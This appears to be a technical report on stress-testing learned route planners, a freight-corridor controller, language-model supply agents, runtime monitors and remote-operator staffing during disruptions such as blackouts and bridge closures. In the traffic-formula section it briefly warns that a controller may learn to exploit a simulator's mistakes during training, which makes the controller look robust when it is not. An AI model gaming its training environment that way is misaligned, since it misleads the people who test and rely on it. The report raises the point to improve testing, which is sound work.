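The simple rule is worth including because learned planners sometimes lose to one. Ba and colleagues tested published solvers, all trained on evenly scattered customers, on standard benchmark problems with more varied layouts. Their comparisons included the nearest-neighbour rule, which always sends a vehicle to the closest unvisited customer. On 99 problems with fewer than 1,000 customers and limited vehicle capacity, nine of the ten solvers that build routes from scratch beat the rule. On problems with 1,000 to 10,000 customers, seven of the ten lost to it, but there were only five such problems.

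### The optimality gap

Researchers usually score a plan by its optimality gap, which is how much worse it is than the best known plan for the same problem:

gap = 100 × (cost of the plan − cost of the best known plan) / cost of the best known plan

In the five-customer example from the start of the report, the best plan covers 22 km. One van takes A, B and C, and the other takes D and E. The only other way to divide the parcels without overloading a van is to send one van to A and D and the other to B, C and E. That plan covers 32 km, so its gap is 10/22, or 45 per cent.

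Now suppose the bridge between A and B closes, and a 20 km detour replaces the 2 km stretch between them.

| | Bridge open | Bridge closed |
|---|---|---|
| Best plan | 22 km | 58 km |
| Other plan | 32 km | 68 km |
| Wasted distance | 10 km | 10 km |
| Optimality gap | 45% | 17% |

The planner wastes the same 10 km in both cases, but its gap falls by more than half because the unavoidable distance has grown. A planner can therefore appear to improve during a disruption when it has not. Testers should report the wasted distance alongside the gap. The reference must also be the best plan with the bridge closed (58 km), not the old 22 km.

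An unusable plan can have a low gap. If the planner leaves out customer C, its vans cover 18 km with the bridge open, which gives a gap of −18 per cent. Testers therefore need to exclude unusable plans from the average and count them separately. They should also check whether any usable plan exists. If none does, as when C orders one more parcel, the planner should report this rather than return a plan that overloads a van.

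A usable plan can also have a negative gap when the reference plan is not the best possible. Yi and colleagues measured most gaps against LKH3, a classical routing program. On one layout their learned solver's routes were 3.3 per cent shorter than LKH3's, so LKH3's routes were at least that far from the best possible. For problems with delivery hours, LKH3 often found no usable plan, and the researchers used another classical program, HGS, with a ten-second limit. One learned solver was 19 per cent worse than HGS on ordinary problems but 4.7 per cent better when customers wanted deliveries at unfamiliar times of day. HGS may have needed more than ten seconds on the unfamiliar problems, so this result doesn't establish that the learned solver handles them well.

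If the cost formula counts only kilometres, a plan with a gap of zero can still deliver urgent medicine six hours late, so testers have to check the loss limits as well as the gap.

### Two layouts that broke a solver

Yi and colleagues' test suite covers three types of routing problem: one vehicle with no capacity limit, a fleet with limited capacity, and a fleet that must also meet delivery hours. Each of its 179 settings has 128 test problems. Every test problem has 100 customers, as in training, so larger problems cannot explain the results.

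The researchers compared their solver, MixRoute, with POMO, the older learned solver it is based on. Both had trained only on evenly scattered customers. The table shows gaps for a fleet with limited capacity.

| Setting | POMO | MixRoute | POMO's average for the family |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers on a thin ring around the depot | 43.3% | −3.3% | 7.1% |
| Customers on two narrow lines, three-quarters of them on one line | 50.6% | 1.6% | 8.3% |
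| Customers packed into one corner | 12.3% | 2.7% | 3.0% |
| Van capacity of 250 instead of 50 | 27.5% | 8.8% | 8.3% |

Across all 11 families of change, POMO's average gap was 3.2 per cent and MixRoute's was 0.9 per cent. But POMO's routes for customers on two lines were one and a half times as long as the reference, which a reader could not tell from its average. Real customers can easily live along two parallel main roads or around a ring road.

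On ordinary problems, the solvers differed by only 0.1 percentage points, so testing on those alone could not have shown which one would collapse. The important difference was in normalisation, the step that rescales the numbers inside a neural network to keep them in a workable range. For each problem, POMO rescales these numbers using their average and spread across that problem's customers. MixRoute blends three kinds of normalisation, with weights that depend on the problem.

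Yi and colleagues' results suggest that the blending played a minor part in the improvement, although they present it as the reason. Switching POMO to batch normalisation, which uses statistics gathered across many problems, cut its average gap from 3.2 to 1.1 per cent, and blending then cut it to 0.9. POMO's original normalisation method therefore caused most of the gap.

MixRoute did worse than the older solver, POMO, when the researchers changed the width of the delivery windows, with a gap of 12.6 per cent against 7.7 per cent. A company that deals mainly with changing appointment times might prefer POMO, even though MixRoute has the better average.

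The researchers trained four copies of MixRoute with different random seeds and tested them on six families. Across the four copies, the gaps ranged from 3.4 to 4.1 per cent for changed capacity and from −0.9 to −0.6 per cent for the ring layouts. All four copies beat POMO on all six families, so luck in training does not explain MixRoute's advantage. But the researchers do not report retraining POMO with different seeds, so it is uncertain whether every copy of POMO would collapse on the ring and the two lines.

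### Larger problems and new layouts

Disruptions can change the number of customers as well as where they are. Askari, Teymourian and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Decision-Making Mechanisms in Neural Routing Solvers*, tested four learned solvers on seven customer layouts, with a single vehicle and no capacity limit. The solvers had trained on 100 evenly scattered customers. The study's main chart shows problems with 500 customers, so most of its bars combine the effects of a larger problem and a new layout. The detailed results make it possible to separate the two:

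| Solver | 100 customers, even | 100 customers, clustered | 500 customers, even | 500 customers, clustered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| POMO | 0.9% | 7.0% | 34.0% | 43.5% |
| AM | 4.4% | 41.4% | 21.0% | 51.8% |
| LEHD | 0.6% | 1.5% | 1.6% | 5.4% |
| L2C-Insert | 0.5% | 1.1% | 2.2% | 5.6% |

POMO and AM have similar results in the last column but different weaknesses. For POMO, increasing the number of customers to 500 adds 33 percentage points to the gap, while clustering them adds only 6. For AM, the larger problem adds 17 points and clustering adds 37. An engineer who saw only the results for 500 clustered customers might spend months training POMO on clusters, even though problem size affects it more.

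LEHD and L2C-Insert perform far better under each change alone, but combining a larger problem with clustering degrades both solvers' performance by more than twice the sum of the separate effects. Testing the two changes only separately would therefore have underestimated their combined effect.

Smaller problems can also be unfamiliar. With limited vehicle capacity and evenly scattered customers, POMO's gap was 10 per cent for 50 customers and 66 per cent for 20. Closing the crossings could leave the van company with small problems like these, by cutting the city into small areas where a van can reach only a few customers.

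One set of results needs checking before anyone relies on it. On a layout called "expansion", LEHD's gap fell from 5.2 per cent with 100 customers to 1.5 per cent with 200, and the rate at which its routes visited the outermost customers in the wrong order fell from 50 per cent to 1 per cent. Doubling the number of customers seems unlikely to make the problem so much easier. The researchers may have generated the larger test set differently under the same name, which a tester could check by plotting a few problems of each size.

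### Why some solvers fail on clusters

Askari and colleagues also examined how the solvers build their routes. POMO tends to sweep clockwise around its starting point, and AM sweeps anticlockwise. As they sweep, both alternate between customers near the edge of the map and those near the middle. This works reasonably well when customers are evenly scattered, but when customers live in separate towns, it sends the vehicle back and forth between the towns.

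LEHD adapts more to where the customers are. The researchers trained a simple model to predict LEHD's later choices from the numbers inside its network, and it identified the stop after next about 80 per cent of the time. To test whether LEHD uses this information, they altered the numbers for later stops on its second-choice route, but not those for the immediate options. This shifted LEHD's output towards the second choice, while altering the numbers in random directions had no such effect. This is good evidence that LEHD plans a few stops ahead, although its lookahead fades after four or five.

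These findings help testers choose layouts. If a planner sweeps around a centre, the natural test is a layout with widely separated clusters. If it looks five stops ahead, testers could build problems in which a choice does harm only after ten stops.

Training POMO on clustered customers improved its results on large problems but worsened them on ordinary ones. Its gap for 500 clustered customers fell from 43.5 to 24.7 per cent, while its gap for 100 evenly scattered customers rose from 0.9 to 3.2 per cent. A company that retrains its planner after a disruption should therefore also repeat the ordinary tests.

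The study also uses two checks that need no reference plan. With one vehicle and straight-line distances, the best route never crosses itself and always visits the outermost customers in order around the edge, so a route that fails either check is longer than necessary. POMO's routes for 500 evenly scattered customers crossed themselves about 50 times on average. However, passing a check does not show that a route is close to the best. On the expansion layout with 500 customers, AM always visited the outermost customers in order, but its routes were still 18 per cent too long.

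### A new layout is not a disruption

These studies change the problem before the vehicle leaves. The solver receives the full list of customers at the start, and nothing changes while it builds the route. In a real disruption, a crossing may close at 5:10 pm, when the vans are spread across the city with half their parcels delivered.

The first obstacle is the planner's limited input. Most of the solvers in these studies receive customers' coordinates and use straight-line distances. Such a solver treats two customers 300 metres apart on opposite banks as close together, even when all four crossings are shut. More training on unusual layouts would not help, because the solver's input does not include the closure.

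Some solvers take a table of distances instead, which can show a closed bridge as a very long journey. Yi and colleagues added their normalisation method to one of these solvers, MatNet, but their test changed only the customers' demands. They explain that their way of preparing the distance tables had made the tables too similar to one another to provide a meaningful change. The obvious next step would be a test with closed roads.

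The second obstacle is that a plan made halfway through the day must account for what has already happened. Suppose the van for A, B and C has just served A when the bridge closes. It is carrying the parcels for B and C, so the planner can't give those customers to the other van unless the vans meet to transfer the parcels. A planner that starts again from the depot would leave out this constraint and might return a plan that the drivers can't carry out. LEHD takes the current stop and the remaining customers as its input, so it could at least accept a half-finished route.

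To test replanning, the company can freeze a simulated day at the moment of the closure and record each van's position, load, remaining range and promised delivery times. It then gives this state to both the planner and the classical optimiser, and each plans routes for the rest of the day. Testers can introduce a second change 20 minutes later, perhaps by reopening the crossing. They should record how many parcels and vans the planner reassigns each time, since a planner that redraws every route after each update could leave vans driving back and forth without delivering much.

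### Controlling trucks on a freight corridor

Simulations that unfold over time come closer to a real disruption. *Simulating Cognitive Smart Freight Corridors with Agent-Based Models and Reinforcement Learning* (Martinez-Ferguson, Camur and colleagues, 2026) models electric trucks on a motorway corridor with five charging stations. About every five minutes, a learned controller can encourage or dissolve platoons, open or close a priority lane, or do nothing. In a platoon, trucks drive close together, and each follower uses 15 per cent less energy. A separate learned agent at each charging station adjusts prices and priorities.

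The study compares three versions of the corridor.

| Version | Trucks | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | All driven manually, with no data links | Fixed routes and individual charging decisions |
| Assisted | 70% assisted, 30% manual | Fixed rules for platoons and charging |
| Cognitive | 70% autonomous, 30% assisted | Learned controller and charging agents |

In preliminary results, the cognitive version moved more trucks than the baseline with less congestion, and the smart corridor's advantage grew when demand was high. These results are encouraging for the corridor as a whole, but they don't isolate the controller's effect, because the trucks, data links and control method all changed together. Even the step from the assisted version to the cognitive one changes both the trucks and the controller. A test of the controller alone would keep the autonomous trucks and replace the learned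 controller with the fixed rules.

The simulator's traffic formula could also affect a stress test more than the choice of controller. It calculates the travel time on a stretch of road as

*t* = *t*₀ × (1 + 0.15 × (*f*/*C*)^β)

where *t*₀ is the time on an empty road, *f* is the traffic flow and *C* is the road's capacity. The usual value of β is 4. Martinez-Ferguson and colleagues chose 2, because the usual value is known to overestimate travel times in congestion and freight traffic slows more gradually. The choice makes no difference when flow equals capacity, but a large one in a severe disruption.

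| Flow compared with capacity | Travel time with β = 2 | Travel time with β = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 1.15 times normal | 1.15 times normal |
| Double, as when an accident halves the capacity of a full road | 1.6 times | 3.4 times |
| Triple | 2.35 times | 13.15 times |

The lower value may well be right for trucks. But if it is too low, the simulated jams will be too mild and every controller will look robust. Testers should run severe disruptions with both values and see whether the ranking of the controllers changes. This also guards against circular testing, where a controller learns to exploit a simulator's mistakes in training and developers then use the same simulator to show how good it is.

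Testers should also check whether the training runs contained any accidents. The controller's 14 inputs include the number of incidents on the corridor. If that number is always zero in training, standard training never adjusts the connections from that input, so they keep their random starting values. The first accident in a test would then push the controller's decisions in an arbitrary direction. A van planner with an input for closed crossings has the same weakness if no crossing closes in its training data. Testers can look for this weakness before running any scenarios by listing the inputs that never vary in training.

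The corridor's learned agents also take a random action 5 per cent of the time during evaluation, or about six times per agent over a simulated ten-hour shift of 125 steps. A badly timed random action could matter during an accident, so testers need repeated runs to separate the effect of the disruption from chance.

### Robustness scores above 1

Testers often summarise results like these in a robustness score. A common version divides performance during the disruption by performance without it, so a score of 0.8 means the system kept 80 per cent of its normal performance. A score above 1 means the system did better when disrupted, which is a reason to doubt the result.

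A score above 1 can simply reflect how the score is calculated. Suppose 100 trucks an hour normally enter the corridor and all of them get through. During a surge, 150 enter and 110 get through. Dividing 110 by the normal 100 gives a score of 1.1, even though 40 more trucks join the queue every hour. Dividing by the 150 trucks that arrived would give 0.73, which reflects the growing queue.

A score above 1 may also be due to chance, especially if the testers ran each condition only a few times. A poor result on undisturbed days also raises the score, because it makes the denominator smaller. Or the disruption may really help. An accident near the entrance, for example, might hold trucks back and prevent a worse jam further on. In that case the controller should have been holding trucks back on normal days too, so even a genuine score above 1 indicates a fault in ordinary operation.

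### Language-model agents

Two steps of the procedure are harder for planners that use language models. The first is sealing, because a language model may have read about most famous disruptions during training, including what companies did and how it turned out. If a test scenario closely follows a well-known port closure, the model may give a good answer from memory. Testers can invent places, goods and combinations of events, or change a decisive fact in a famous case and see whether the answer changes. They also need to use the same version of the model throughout, because a supplier may update it between rounds of testing.

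Second, testers should run each test repeatedly, because a language model can give different answers to the same question. An average can hide a dangerous answer. If an agent orders 100 units in 19 runs and 2,000 in the twentieth, its average order is 195, though it never ordered close to that amount. Testers should report how often an order would cause a loss above a set limit, and look at the most extreme orders individually.

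Small errors can also grow as they pass along a supply chain. Suppose a shop, a wholesaler and a factory each keep two days' stock at the latest level of demand. Demand then rises from 100 to 110 units a day.

| Stage | Orders received | Rise in stock target | Order placed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shop | 110 | 20 | 130 |
| Wholesaler | 130 | 60 | 190 |
| Factory | 190 | 180 | 370 |

A rise of 10 per cent at the shop becomes an order for 370 units at the factory, even though nobody in the chain has miscalculated. Supply-chain researchers call this the bullwhip effect. It makes a known weakness of language-model agents more serious. Baek and colleagues found that the models sometimes mistook random noise for a shift in demand. If the extra ten units were noise, a test of the shop's agent alone would show an order only 20 units too large. The company should therefore run the whole chain repeatedly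 and measure how much orders vary at each stage.

### Signs of a misleading result

A solver has an unfair advantage if it has trained on something close to the test. On the tightly packed corner layout, a version of POMO trained on several layouts had a gap of 1.4 per cent, against 2.7 for MixRoute. Yi and colleagues attribute this to similar layouts in POMO's training. Likewise, at a vehicle capacity of 250, a solver trained on varied capacities had a gap of 0.8 per cent, against 8.8 for MixRoute. These results are a good reason to train on disruptions the company expects, but they don't show how the solvers would handle one that is new to all of them.

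Test results can also look too good if the same tests were used to choose the design. Yi and colleagues compared seven ways of mixing normalisation methods on the settings used for their main results, and their main version had the lowest average gap. Unless they chose that version beforehand, the published figure slightly overstates its performance. The effect is probably small, because even the worst of the seven had an average gap of 1.7 per cent, well below POMO's 3.2. A company can avoid the problem by choosing the design on one set of families and testing it on another.

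A learned planner can look better than it is when testers compare it with a weak classical program. On the six largest capacity problems in the benchmark by Ba and colleagues, a learned solver called SIL had an average gap of 7.4 per cent, which beat the 7.9 per cent of HGS, a common choice of comparison. But AILS-II, a newer classical program that papers on learned solvers rarely use, had a gap of 1.6 per cent. Testers should ask a specialist in classical routing to choose and tune the comparison program, preferably someone with no stake in the learned planner.

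Ba and colleagues count a problem as unsolved if the solver runs out of memory, takes more than ten hours or returns a route over twice as long as the best known one. They calculate the average gap from the best known route only over the solved problems. They report both this gap and how many problems went unsolved, which is good practice, but a reader who looks only at the gap can reach the wrong conclusion. The table compares two learned solvers, BQ and L2C-Insert, on single-vehicle problems.

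| Number of customers | BQ: gap | BQ: solved | L2C-Insert: gap | L2C-Insert: solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1,000 | 5.0% | 68 of 69 | 4.4% | 69 of 69 |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 19.0% | 92 of 109 | 18.1% | 109 of 109 |
| 10,000 to 100,000 | 52.0% | 4 of 50 | 30.9% | 50 of 50 |
| All | 14.0% | 164 of 228 | 16.8% | 228 of 228 |

BQ has the larger gap in every size group but the smaller gap overall. It failed on nearly all of the largest problems, so its average comes mostly from easy ones. The van company could make the same mistake if its simulator discarded runs in which the planner returned no plan. The results should include those runs, scored by what the vans would do without a plan.

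## Testing detection, fallback and the staff who step in

A planner that returns a bad plan, or none, does not always cause harm. Suppose it routes a van over a closed bridge, and a separate check rejects the route and keeps the van in the depot. The planner has failed, but the decision system has kept everyone safe. The wider system can also fail when the planner works. After the December 2025 blackout, Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune that he saw no sign of a software failure in the cars, and called the event an "operational management failure".

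To survive a planner's failure, a decision system must detect that conditions are new, choose a fallback, hand over to the person or system that carries it out, and recover. Errors at each step lower the overall recovery rate, as *RoboMonitor* (2026) shows for a robot that packs reels. The robot had 18 failures in 40 trials. The monitor detected 15 of them, and the robot recovered from 13 of those. Detection and recovery each worked more than 80 per cent of the time, but the robot recovered from only 72 per cent of all its failures. With only 18 failures, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 59 to 96 per cent. The designers had also defined the recoveries in advance, and a new kind of disruption may need one that nobody has defined.

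### How a monitor scores novelty

A runtime monitor is a program that checks a system while it works and raises an alarm when something looks wrong. Wang, Zhou and colleagues, in *REDOUBT*, built one for learned software that plans a car's path. The planner already turns each traffic scene, with its vehicles, obstacles and map, into a list of numbers. The monitor calculates how unusual that list is:

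1. During training, a neural network learns a smooth flow that carries points from a simple known distribution, a mixture of bell curves, to the lists that familiar scenes produce.
2. For a new scene, the monitor runs the flow backwards from the scene's list, *z*₁, to its starting point, *z*₀.
3. It takes the log-probability density of the starting point and subtracts the total amount by which the flow spreads points out on the way, since spreading makes them sparser.

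In symbols, log *p*₁(*z*₁) = log *p*₀(*z*₀) − ∫ ∇·*u* d*t*, where *u* is the velocity of the flow. The monitor then combines this log-density with a measure of the planner's confidence in its candidate paths, and a low result means the scene is unfamiliar.

The researchers tested the monitor on a driving dataset with 73 types of scene. They treated the more common half of these types, which made up 95 per cent of the data, as familiar and the rest as unfamiliar. They set the threshold so that 95 per cent of familiar scenes passed. In simulations where other traffic reacted to the car, the monitor failed to flag 61 per cent of unfamiliar scenes on average across four planners, an improvement on the 74 per cent missed by the best older method.

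These unfamiliar scenes were only rarer events from the same dataset, such as driving through a drop-off area. A flooded city might look stranger and so be easier to detect, but it might also be undetectable if the planner's input cannot represent a closed road.

### Missed events and false alarms

A more sensitive monitor catches more new events but also raises more false alarms. Suppose each of the van company's 300 vans encounters ten scenes an hour, and 1 per cent of scenes are unfamiliar. Each hour, the fleet encounters 2,970 familiar scenes and 30 unfamiliar ones. Each alarm takes a remote worker two minutes.

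| Familiar scenes flagged | Unfamiliar scenes flagged | False alarms an hour | Real alarms an hour | Staff needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 16% | 30 | 5 | 1.2 |
| 5% | 39% | 149 | 12 | 5.3 |
| 20% | 69% | 594 | 21 | 20.5 |

The middle row uses the rates from Wang, Zhou and colleagues. The other rows assume that the scores of familiar and unfamiliar scenes follow bell curves of equal width, placed to match those rates. At the middle setting, only one alarm in 14 is real, so staff may start to dismiss them all. The most sensitive setting would need 20 people on an ordinary day, but the company has 12.

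Dai and colleagues recommend choosing thresholds by weighing missed events, false alarms, delay and the workload of human reviewers together. Testers should do this for a disrupted day as well as a normal one. If a disruption makes half of all scenes unfamiliar, the 5 per cent setting produces about 650 alarms an hour. The monitor would be detecting the disruption, but 12 people could not answer nearly that many alarms.

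A monitor can also check the plan instead of the scene. *REDOUBT* includes a network that predicts whether a planned path will end in a collision or leave the road. When set to catch 95 per cent of the plans that led to an at-fault collision, the network also flagged 58 per cent of the plans that did not.

Using both checks, the monitor caught 91 per cent of potentially unsafe cases. But the researchers counted every unfamiliar scene as potentially unsafe, even if the car drove through it without trouble. The figure also means little without a false-alarm rate, since a monitor that flagged everything would score 100 per cent.

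An alarm must also arrive early enough to act on. *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) combines a detector of current failure with a network that predicts where a robot's proposed action will lead. Such a monitor might alert a van before it joins a queue on a bridge, while it can still turn round. Testers should therefore record how much time each alarm leaves to respond.

### When every input looks ordinary

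Some harmful events contain no unusual input. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) notes that methods which score one input at a time do not fully capture failures that build up from many related errors. Sinha and colleagues also ask how many missed detections in a row a robot can tolerate, because a condition such as darkness affects every image on a trip.

Suppose a van's travel times between stops differ from the plan with a standard deviation of six minutes. About one leg in six will run at least six minutes late, so a single delay of that size is unremarkable. If heavy traffic makes ten legs in a row six minutes late, the medicine for the last stop arrives an hour late, although no single leg would trigger an alarm. If the errors were independent, their total over ten legs would have a standard deviation of only 19 minutes, so a 60-minute delay would be very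 unusual. A monitor that tracks the running total would flag it.

Errors can also add up across vehicles. If each van has a 1 per cent chance of meeting a dark traffic light in any ten minutes, about three vans in the fleet will meet one. In a citywide outage the number might be 200, but each van still meets only a dark light, which is a familiar event. A fleet-wide counter that raises an alarm when more than ten vans meet dark lights in ten minutes would catch the outage within minutes. If lights failed independently, it would give a false alarm about once every three or four weeks. Real lights fail in groups, so testers should set the threshold from the city's records of small outages.

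A planner can fail even in a familiar type of scene. Wang, Zhou and colleagues describe a left turn through dense traffic in which the planned path led to a collision, although the planner's training data included scenes of this type. Other errors hardly matter. In an example from Sinha and colleagues, a delivery drone that fails to recognise a distant bird is in much less danger than one that misses a nearby tree. Testers should therefore score a monitor by the breaches of loss limits it prevents, as well as by the unusual inputs it finds.

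### Four fallbacks and how each becomes a hazard

Once the alarm sounds, the van needs a fallback. Sinha and colleagues warn that a fallback can add its own hazards, for instance if their drone responds to a faulty sensor by landing on a busy road. The van company has four main fallbacks to choose from.

| Fallback | When it works | When it becomes the hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | One van, off the road, for a short time | Vans stop in traffic lanes, or many stop together |
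| Use a simpler rule | The disruption leaves the rule's own assumptions intact | The rule sends every van to the same bridge |
| Ask a person to confirm | Requests are few and unrelated | Requests arrive faster than staff can answer |
| Suspend service | There is enough warning and somewhere to park | Vans carry urgent goods, or all head home at once |

A van that stops may have parked at the roadside or paused in a live traffic lane, so testers should record where each van stops as well as whether it stops. Engineers use the term "minimal risk condition" for a stable state that a vehicle reaches when it can't finish its trip, such as being parked at the roadside. Smith wants the definition to set a minimum standard, so that pausing in a live traffic lane would not count where a human driver would have kept moving.

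An empty vehicle that stops can be dangerous even if it hits nothing. *Waymo blocks Dallas road as first responders rush to explosion* (DeLatte, 2026) describes body-camera video from a fatal gas explosion at a block of flats, where a deputy constable had to climb into an empty Waymo and drive it out of the way of emergency crews. Waiting can also flatten a vehicle's battery, as happened after the July fireworks. If a van has 4 kWh left and its computers and heating draw 2 kW, it can wait for two hours at most.

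A simpler rule is attractive in a large disruption because it needs no staff or mobile network. When traffic lights are dark, for example, vans could treat every junction as a four-way stop and never ask a remote worker for confirmation. But the confirmations may have been preventing accidents. The company can check by logging what each van proposed and what the worker answered. If the worker changes the van's choice once in 1,000 requests, confirmation causes 999 needless stops for each correction, and testers can judge how serious the corrected mistakes were.

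Dai and colleagues suggest escalating in stages. When a measurement crosses its threshold, the system narrows the actions it may take. If the problem persists, it switches to a more conservative policy, and if the risk stays high, a person must authorise each commitment. This suits a company that places a few large orders a day. For a fleet of 300 vans in a blackout, the last stage would send staff the most requests when they are busiest. The fleet needs a final fallback that works without an answer, such as parking in the next legal space after three minutes without a reply.

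### The queue for remote staff

On an ordinary day, each van asks for help about once every two hours and each answer takes two minutes. The fleet makes about 150 requests an hour, which keeps five of the 12 staff busy. Call centres use the Erlang C formula to find the chance that a caller has to wait. With *N* staff, of whom *A* are busy on average, it is

*P* = *B* / (1 + *A* + *A*²/2! + … + *A*^(*N*−1)/(*N*−1)! + *B*), where *B* = (*A*^*N*/*N*!) × *N*/(*N* − *A*)

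For *A* = 5 and *N* = 12, only about one request in 170 (0.6 per cent) has to wait, typically for less than 20 seconds, so a manager could reasonably conclude that the team is too large.

In a citywide outage, each van drives for only ten minutes before it needs help again. Erlang C no longer applies, because it assumes that staff can keep up and that requests keep arriving at the same rate however many callers are waiting. A waiting van makes no new requests, so the queue reaches a limit:

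1. Twelve staff who take two minutes per answer can handle at most 360 requests an hour, or six a minute.
2. With every member of staff busy, 300 vans take turns at six a minute, so each van's full cycle lasts 50 minutes.
3. In that time a van drives for 10 minutes, gets help for 2 and waits for 38.
4. At any moment, about 60 vans are moving, 12 are getting help and 228 are waiting.

The table compares possible remedies, using average times.

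| Situation | Moving | Getting help | Waiting | Length of each stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day, 12 staff | 295 | 5 | 0 | 2 minutes |
| Outage, 12 staff | 60 | 12 | 228 | 40 minutes |
| Outage, 24 staff | 120 | 24 | 156 | 15 minutes |
| Outage, 12 staff, one-minute answers | 120 | 12 | 168 | 15 minutes |
| Outage, 12 staff, 72 vans | 60 | 12 | 0 | 2 minutes |

Doubling the staff still leaves more than half the fleet waiting. To avoid saturation, the company would need about 50 staff, because each van needs a staff member for 2 minutes in every 12. Some vans would still have to wait, since the number needing help would average 50 and exceed 50 about half the time. Answering nearly every van immediately would take about 63 staff. Alternatively, the company could limit the fleet to 72 vans for 12 staff.

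During the outage, a fleet of 72 keeps as many vans moving as a fleet of 300. The other 228 would stand in the road, so the company can take them out of service without losing any deliveries, but it has to act quickly. If all 300 vans start requesting help at the new rate and wait in traffic lanes, about 140 will be waiting after ten minutes. After roughly 20 minutes, more than ten will have been stopped for over 15 minutes, which breaks the fleet's limit.

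After the company suspends service, vans that need help on the way home still add requests to the queue. If each trip to the depot takes 30 minutes of driving and three requests, the whole fleet makes 900 requests, which take 12 staff two and a half hours. The company could instead park most vans at the kerb and let one leave whenever another gets home, with 72 on the road at a time. The return would take about as long, but the waiting vans would no longer block traffic. Waymo did something similar in December 2025, when it told cars to pull over so that it could return them to depots in waves.

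Goodall (2024), in *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems*, illustrates the same problem at a national scale. If every American vehicle drove itself and needed five minutes of help once every 397 hours, 19,072 remote operators working in shifts could support them all. But about 147,000 vehicles are on the road in Boston alone at any moment, and an emergency could leave them all needing help at once. The shortfall would be even larger because many of the 19,072 operators would be off shift. The 397-hour figure is based on how often Waymo's software disengaged in California in 2018, so it is only a rough guide to how often vehicles would need help today.

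### Who answers, and in what order

If staff answer requests in order of arrival, a van blocking an ambulance waits 38 minutes, although the company's loss limit allows the ambulance to be delayed by only two minutes. *FleetAgent* (2026) proposes software that identifies which vehicles are likely to need an operator and summarises their situation from short data messages. Ranking requests can put the most urgent vans first, though it doesn't shorten the total queue. A tester should place one van in an ambulance's path during a simulated surge and measure how long the van takes to move.

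Smith suspects that companies can make delays worse than the shortage of staff alone would if they handle requests poorly, including in how they rank and reassign them. How companies assign roles matters too. *Control Center Framework for Teleoperation Support of Automated Vehicles on Public Roads* (2025) separates a fleet manager, who oversees all the vehicles, from remote operators, who each deal with one. It cites earlier arguments that one person can't do both jobs at once. In a surge, a fleet manager will be tempted to help with the queue. That would add 30 answers an hour but leave nobody to decide whether to suspend the service.

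Staff may be able to handle more than one request at a time. *Introducing ROADS* (2025) found this feasible within limits in a study of vehicles at roadworks, and participants were more satisfied with two requests than with one. But its data came from "alert and refreshed" operators. An operator in the third hour of a blackout may be slower, so a company that doubled its assumed capacity on this evidence would be taking a risk.

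### Injecting faults

Testers can check many parts of the chain by fault injection, which means deliberately giving a running system false, missing or delayed data. Hutchison, Zizyte and colleagues, in *Robustness Testing of Autonomy Software*, tested 17 robots, vehicles and software packages over five years and analysed more than 150 bugs. Their program intercepted messages between the parts of a system and changed selected values in some of them.

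A single bad value in one field triggered 42 per cent of the bugs, and one message with several bad values triggered another 22 per cent. Testers can therefore find many bugs by changing one thing at a time, although such testing finds simple bugs more easily than complicated ones. Of the 133 bugs that the researchers could classify this way, 74 appeared only if the system had received other messages first or kept running afterwards. One vehicle, for instance, broke its speed limit only in reverse, because the software compared a negative speed with a positive limit, so a test that sent one bad message to an idle vehicle would have missed the bug.

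Testers also need to look for failures that don't crash the software. In one system with written safety rules, 64 per cent of the bugs broke a rule without causing a crash or hang. In another system, a robot received a speed reading of "not a number", a standard code for an invalid result. Checking whether this code is above or below a limit always gives the answer false, so the software never detected that the robot was above its limit, and the robot kept accelerating. A van that is meant to return when its battery falls below 10 per cent could fail in the same way if it received this code as its battery reading.

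Hutchison and colleagues judged that checks on individual values could have prevented 58 of the bugs, and that checks for consistency between values could have prevented 40. Only 14 would have passed both kinds of check. These checks do not help against a false value that looks valid, such as a map update marking an open bridge as shut. The company should also inject plausible errors like this and see whether the vans' cameras or the staff detect them.

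### Deliberate outages and lost links

Chaos engineering is the practice of causing small outages in a live system to find out whether it keeps working. Netflix popularized it with Chaos Monkey, a program that shut down Netflix's own servers at random. When a test involves vans, a mistake can block a street, so the van operator should begin in a small area at a quiet hour, write down what it expects to happen, and set a condition for ending the test.

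The company might send half its remote staff on a break for 20 minutes on an ordinary day. The remaining six could handle 180 requests an hour, and 150 would arrive. More than half of the requests would wait, typically for about two minutes. This would test whether the queue display, the alarms and the reserve staff work, but it is much milder than an outage.

To reproduce saturation, the company could put 25 vans and one remote worker on a closed site and make the vans request help every ten minutes. The test would have the same ratio of vans to staff as the full fleet and the same 50-minute cycle, with 5 vans moving, 1 getting help and 19 waiting. It would exaggerate delays on an ordinary day, because a lone worker has no colleagues to take requests that arrive while they are busy. About 40 per cent of requests would wait, compared with 0.6 per cent for the full team.

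Testers should cut the mobile link while a van is driving, while it is waiting for an answer, and halfway through receiving one. CBS News quotes Billy Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, as saying that Waymo's cars could have pulled over without mobile service. Testers can check whether a particular vehicle pulls over when it loses service, and where.

Reconnection also needs testing. If all 300 vans have stopped and each sends a request when the network comes back, the last one waits nearly 50 minutes. Goodall lists other ways to immobilise driverless vehicles, including false closures on digital maps and a traffic cone on the bonnet. He discusses them as tools a government might use to keep people at home, but they would also be useful faults to inject in tests.

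### Drills with emergency services

A drill with real people can uncover problems that a simulation misses, because a simulation contains only the delays and dependencies that its designers included. A drill can reveal that the emergency number is out of date, that the depot gate needs electricity, or that the only manager allowed to suspend the service is on a plane. At NATS, a model of the flight-plan software could not have shown that the on-call engineer was 90 minutes from the site.

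The fire brigade, ambulance service and police should take part in drills, using the equipment and telephone numbers they would use in an emergency. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that first responders struggled to move stalled cars during the blackout. A drill can measure how long it takes a firefighter who has never seen the van to move it, including at night and with a flat battery. It can also include a call to the company's emergency line while the remote staff are overloaded.

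Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) quotes Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, who wants companies to have backup remote operations for catastrophic failures. If the van company has a backup centre, the drill should include switching off the main one without warning. A backup that shares the main centre's power supply, network or login system may fail with it.

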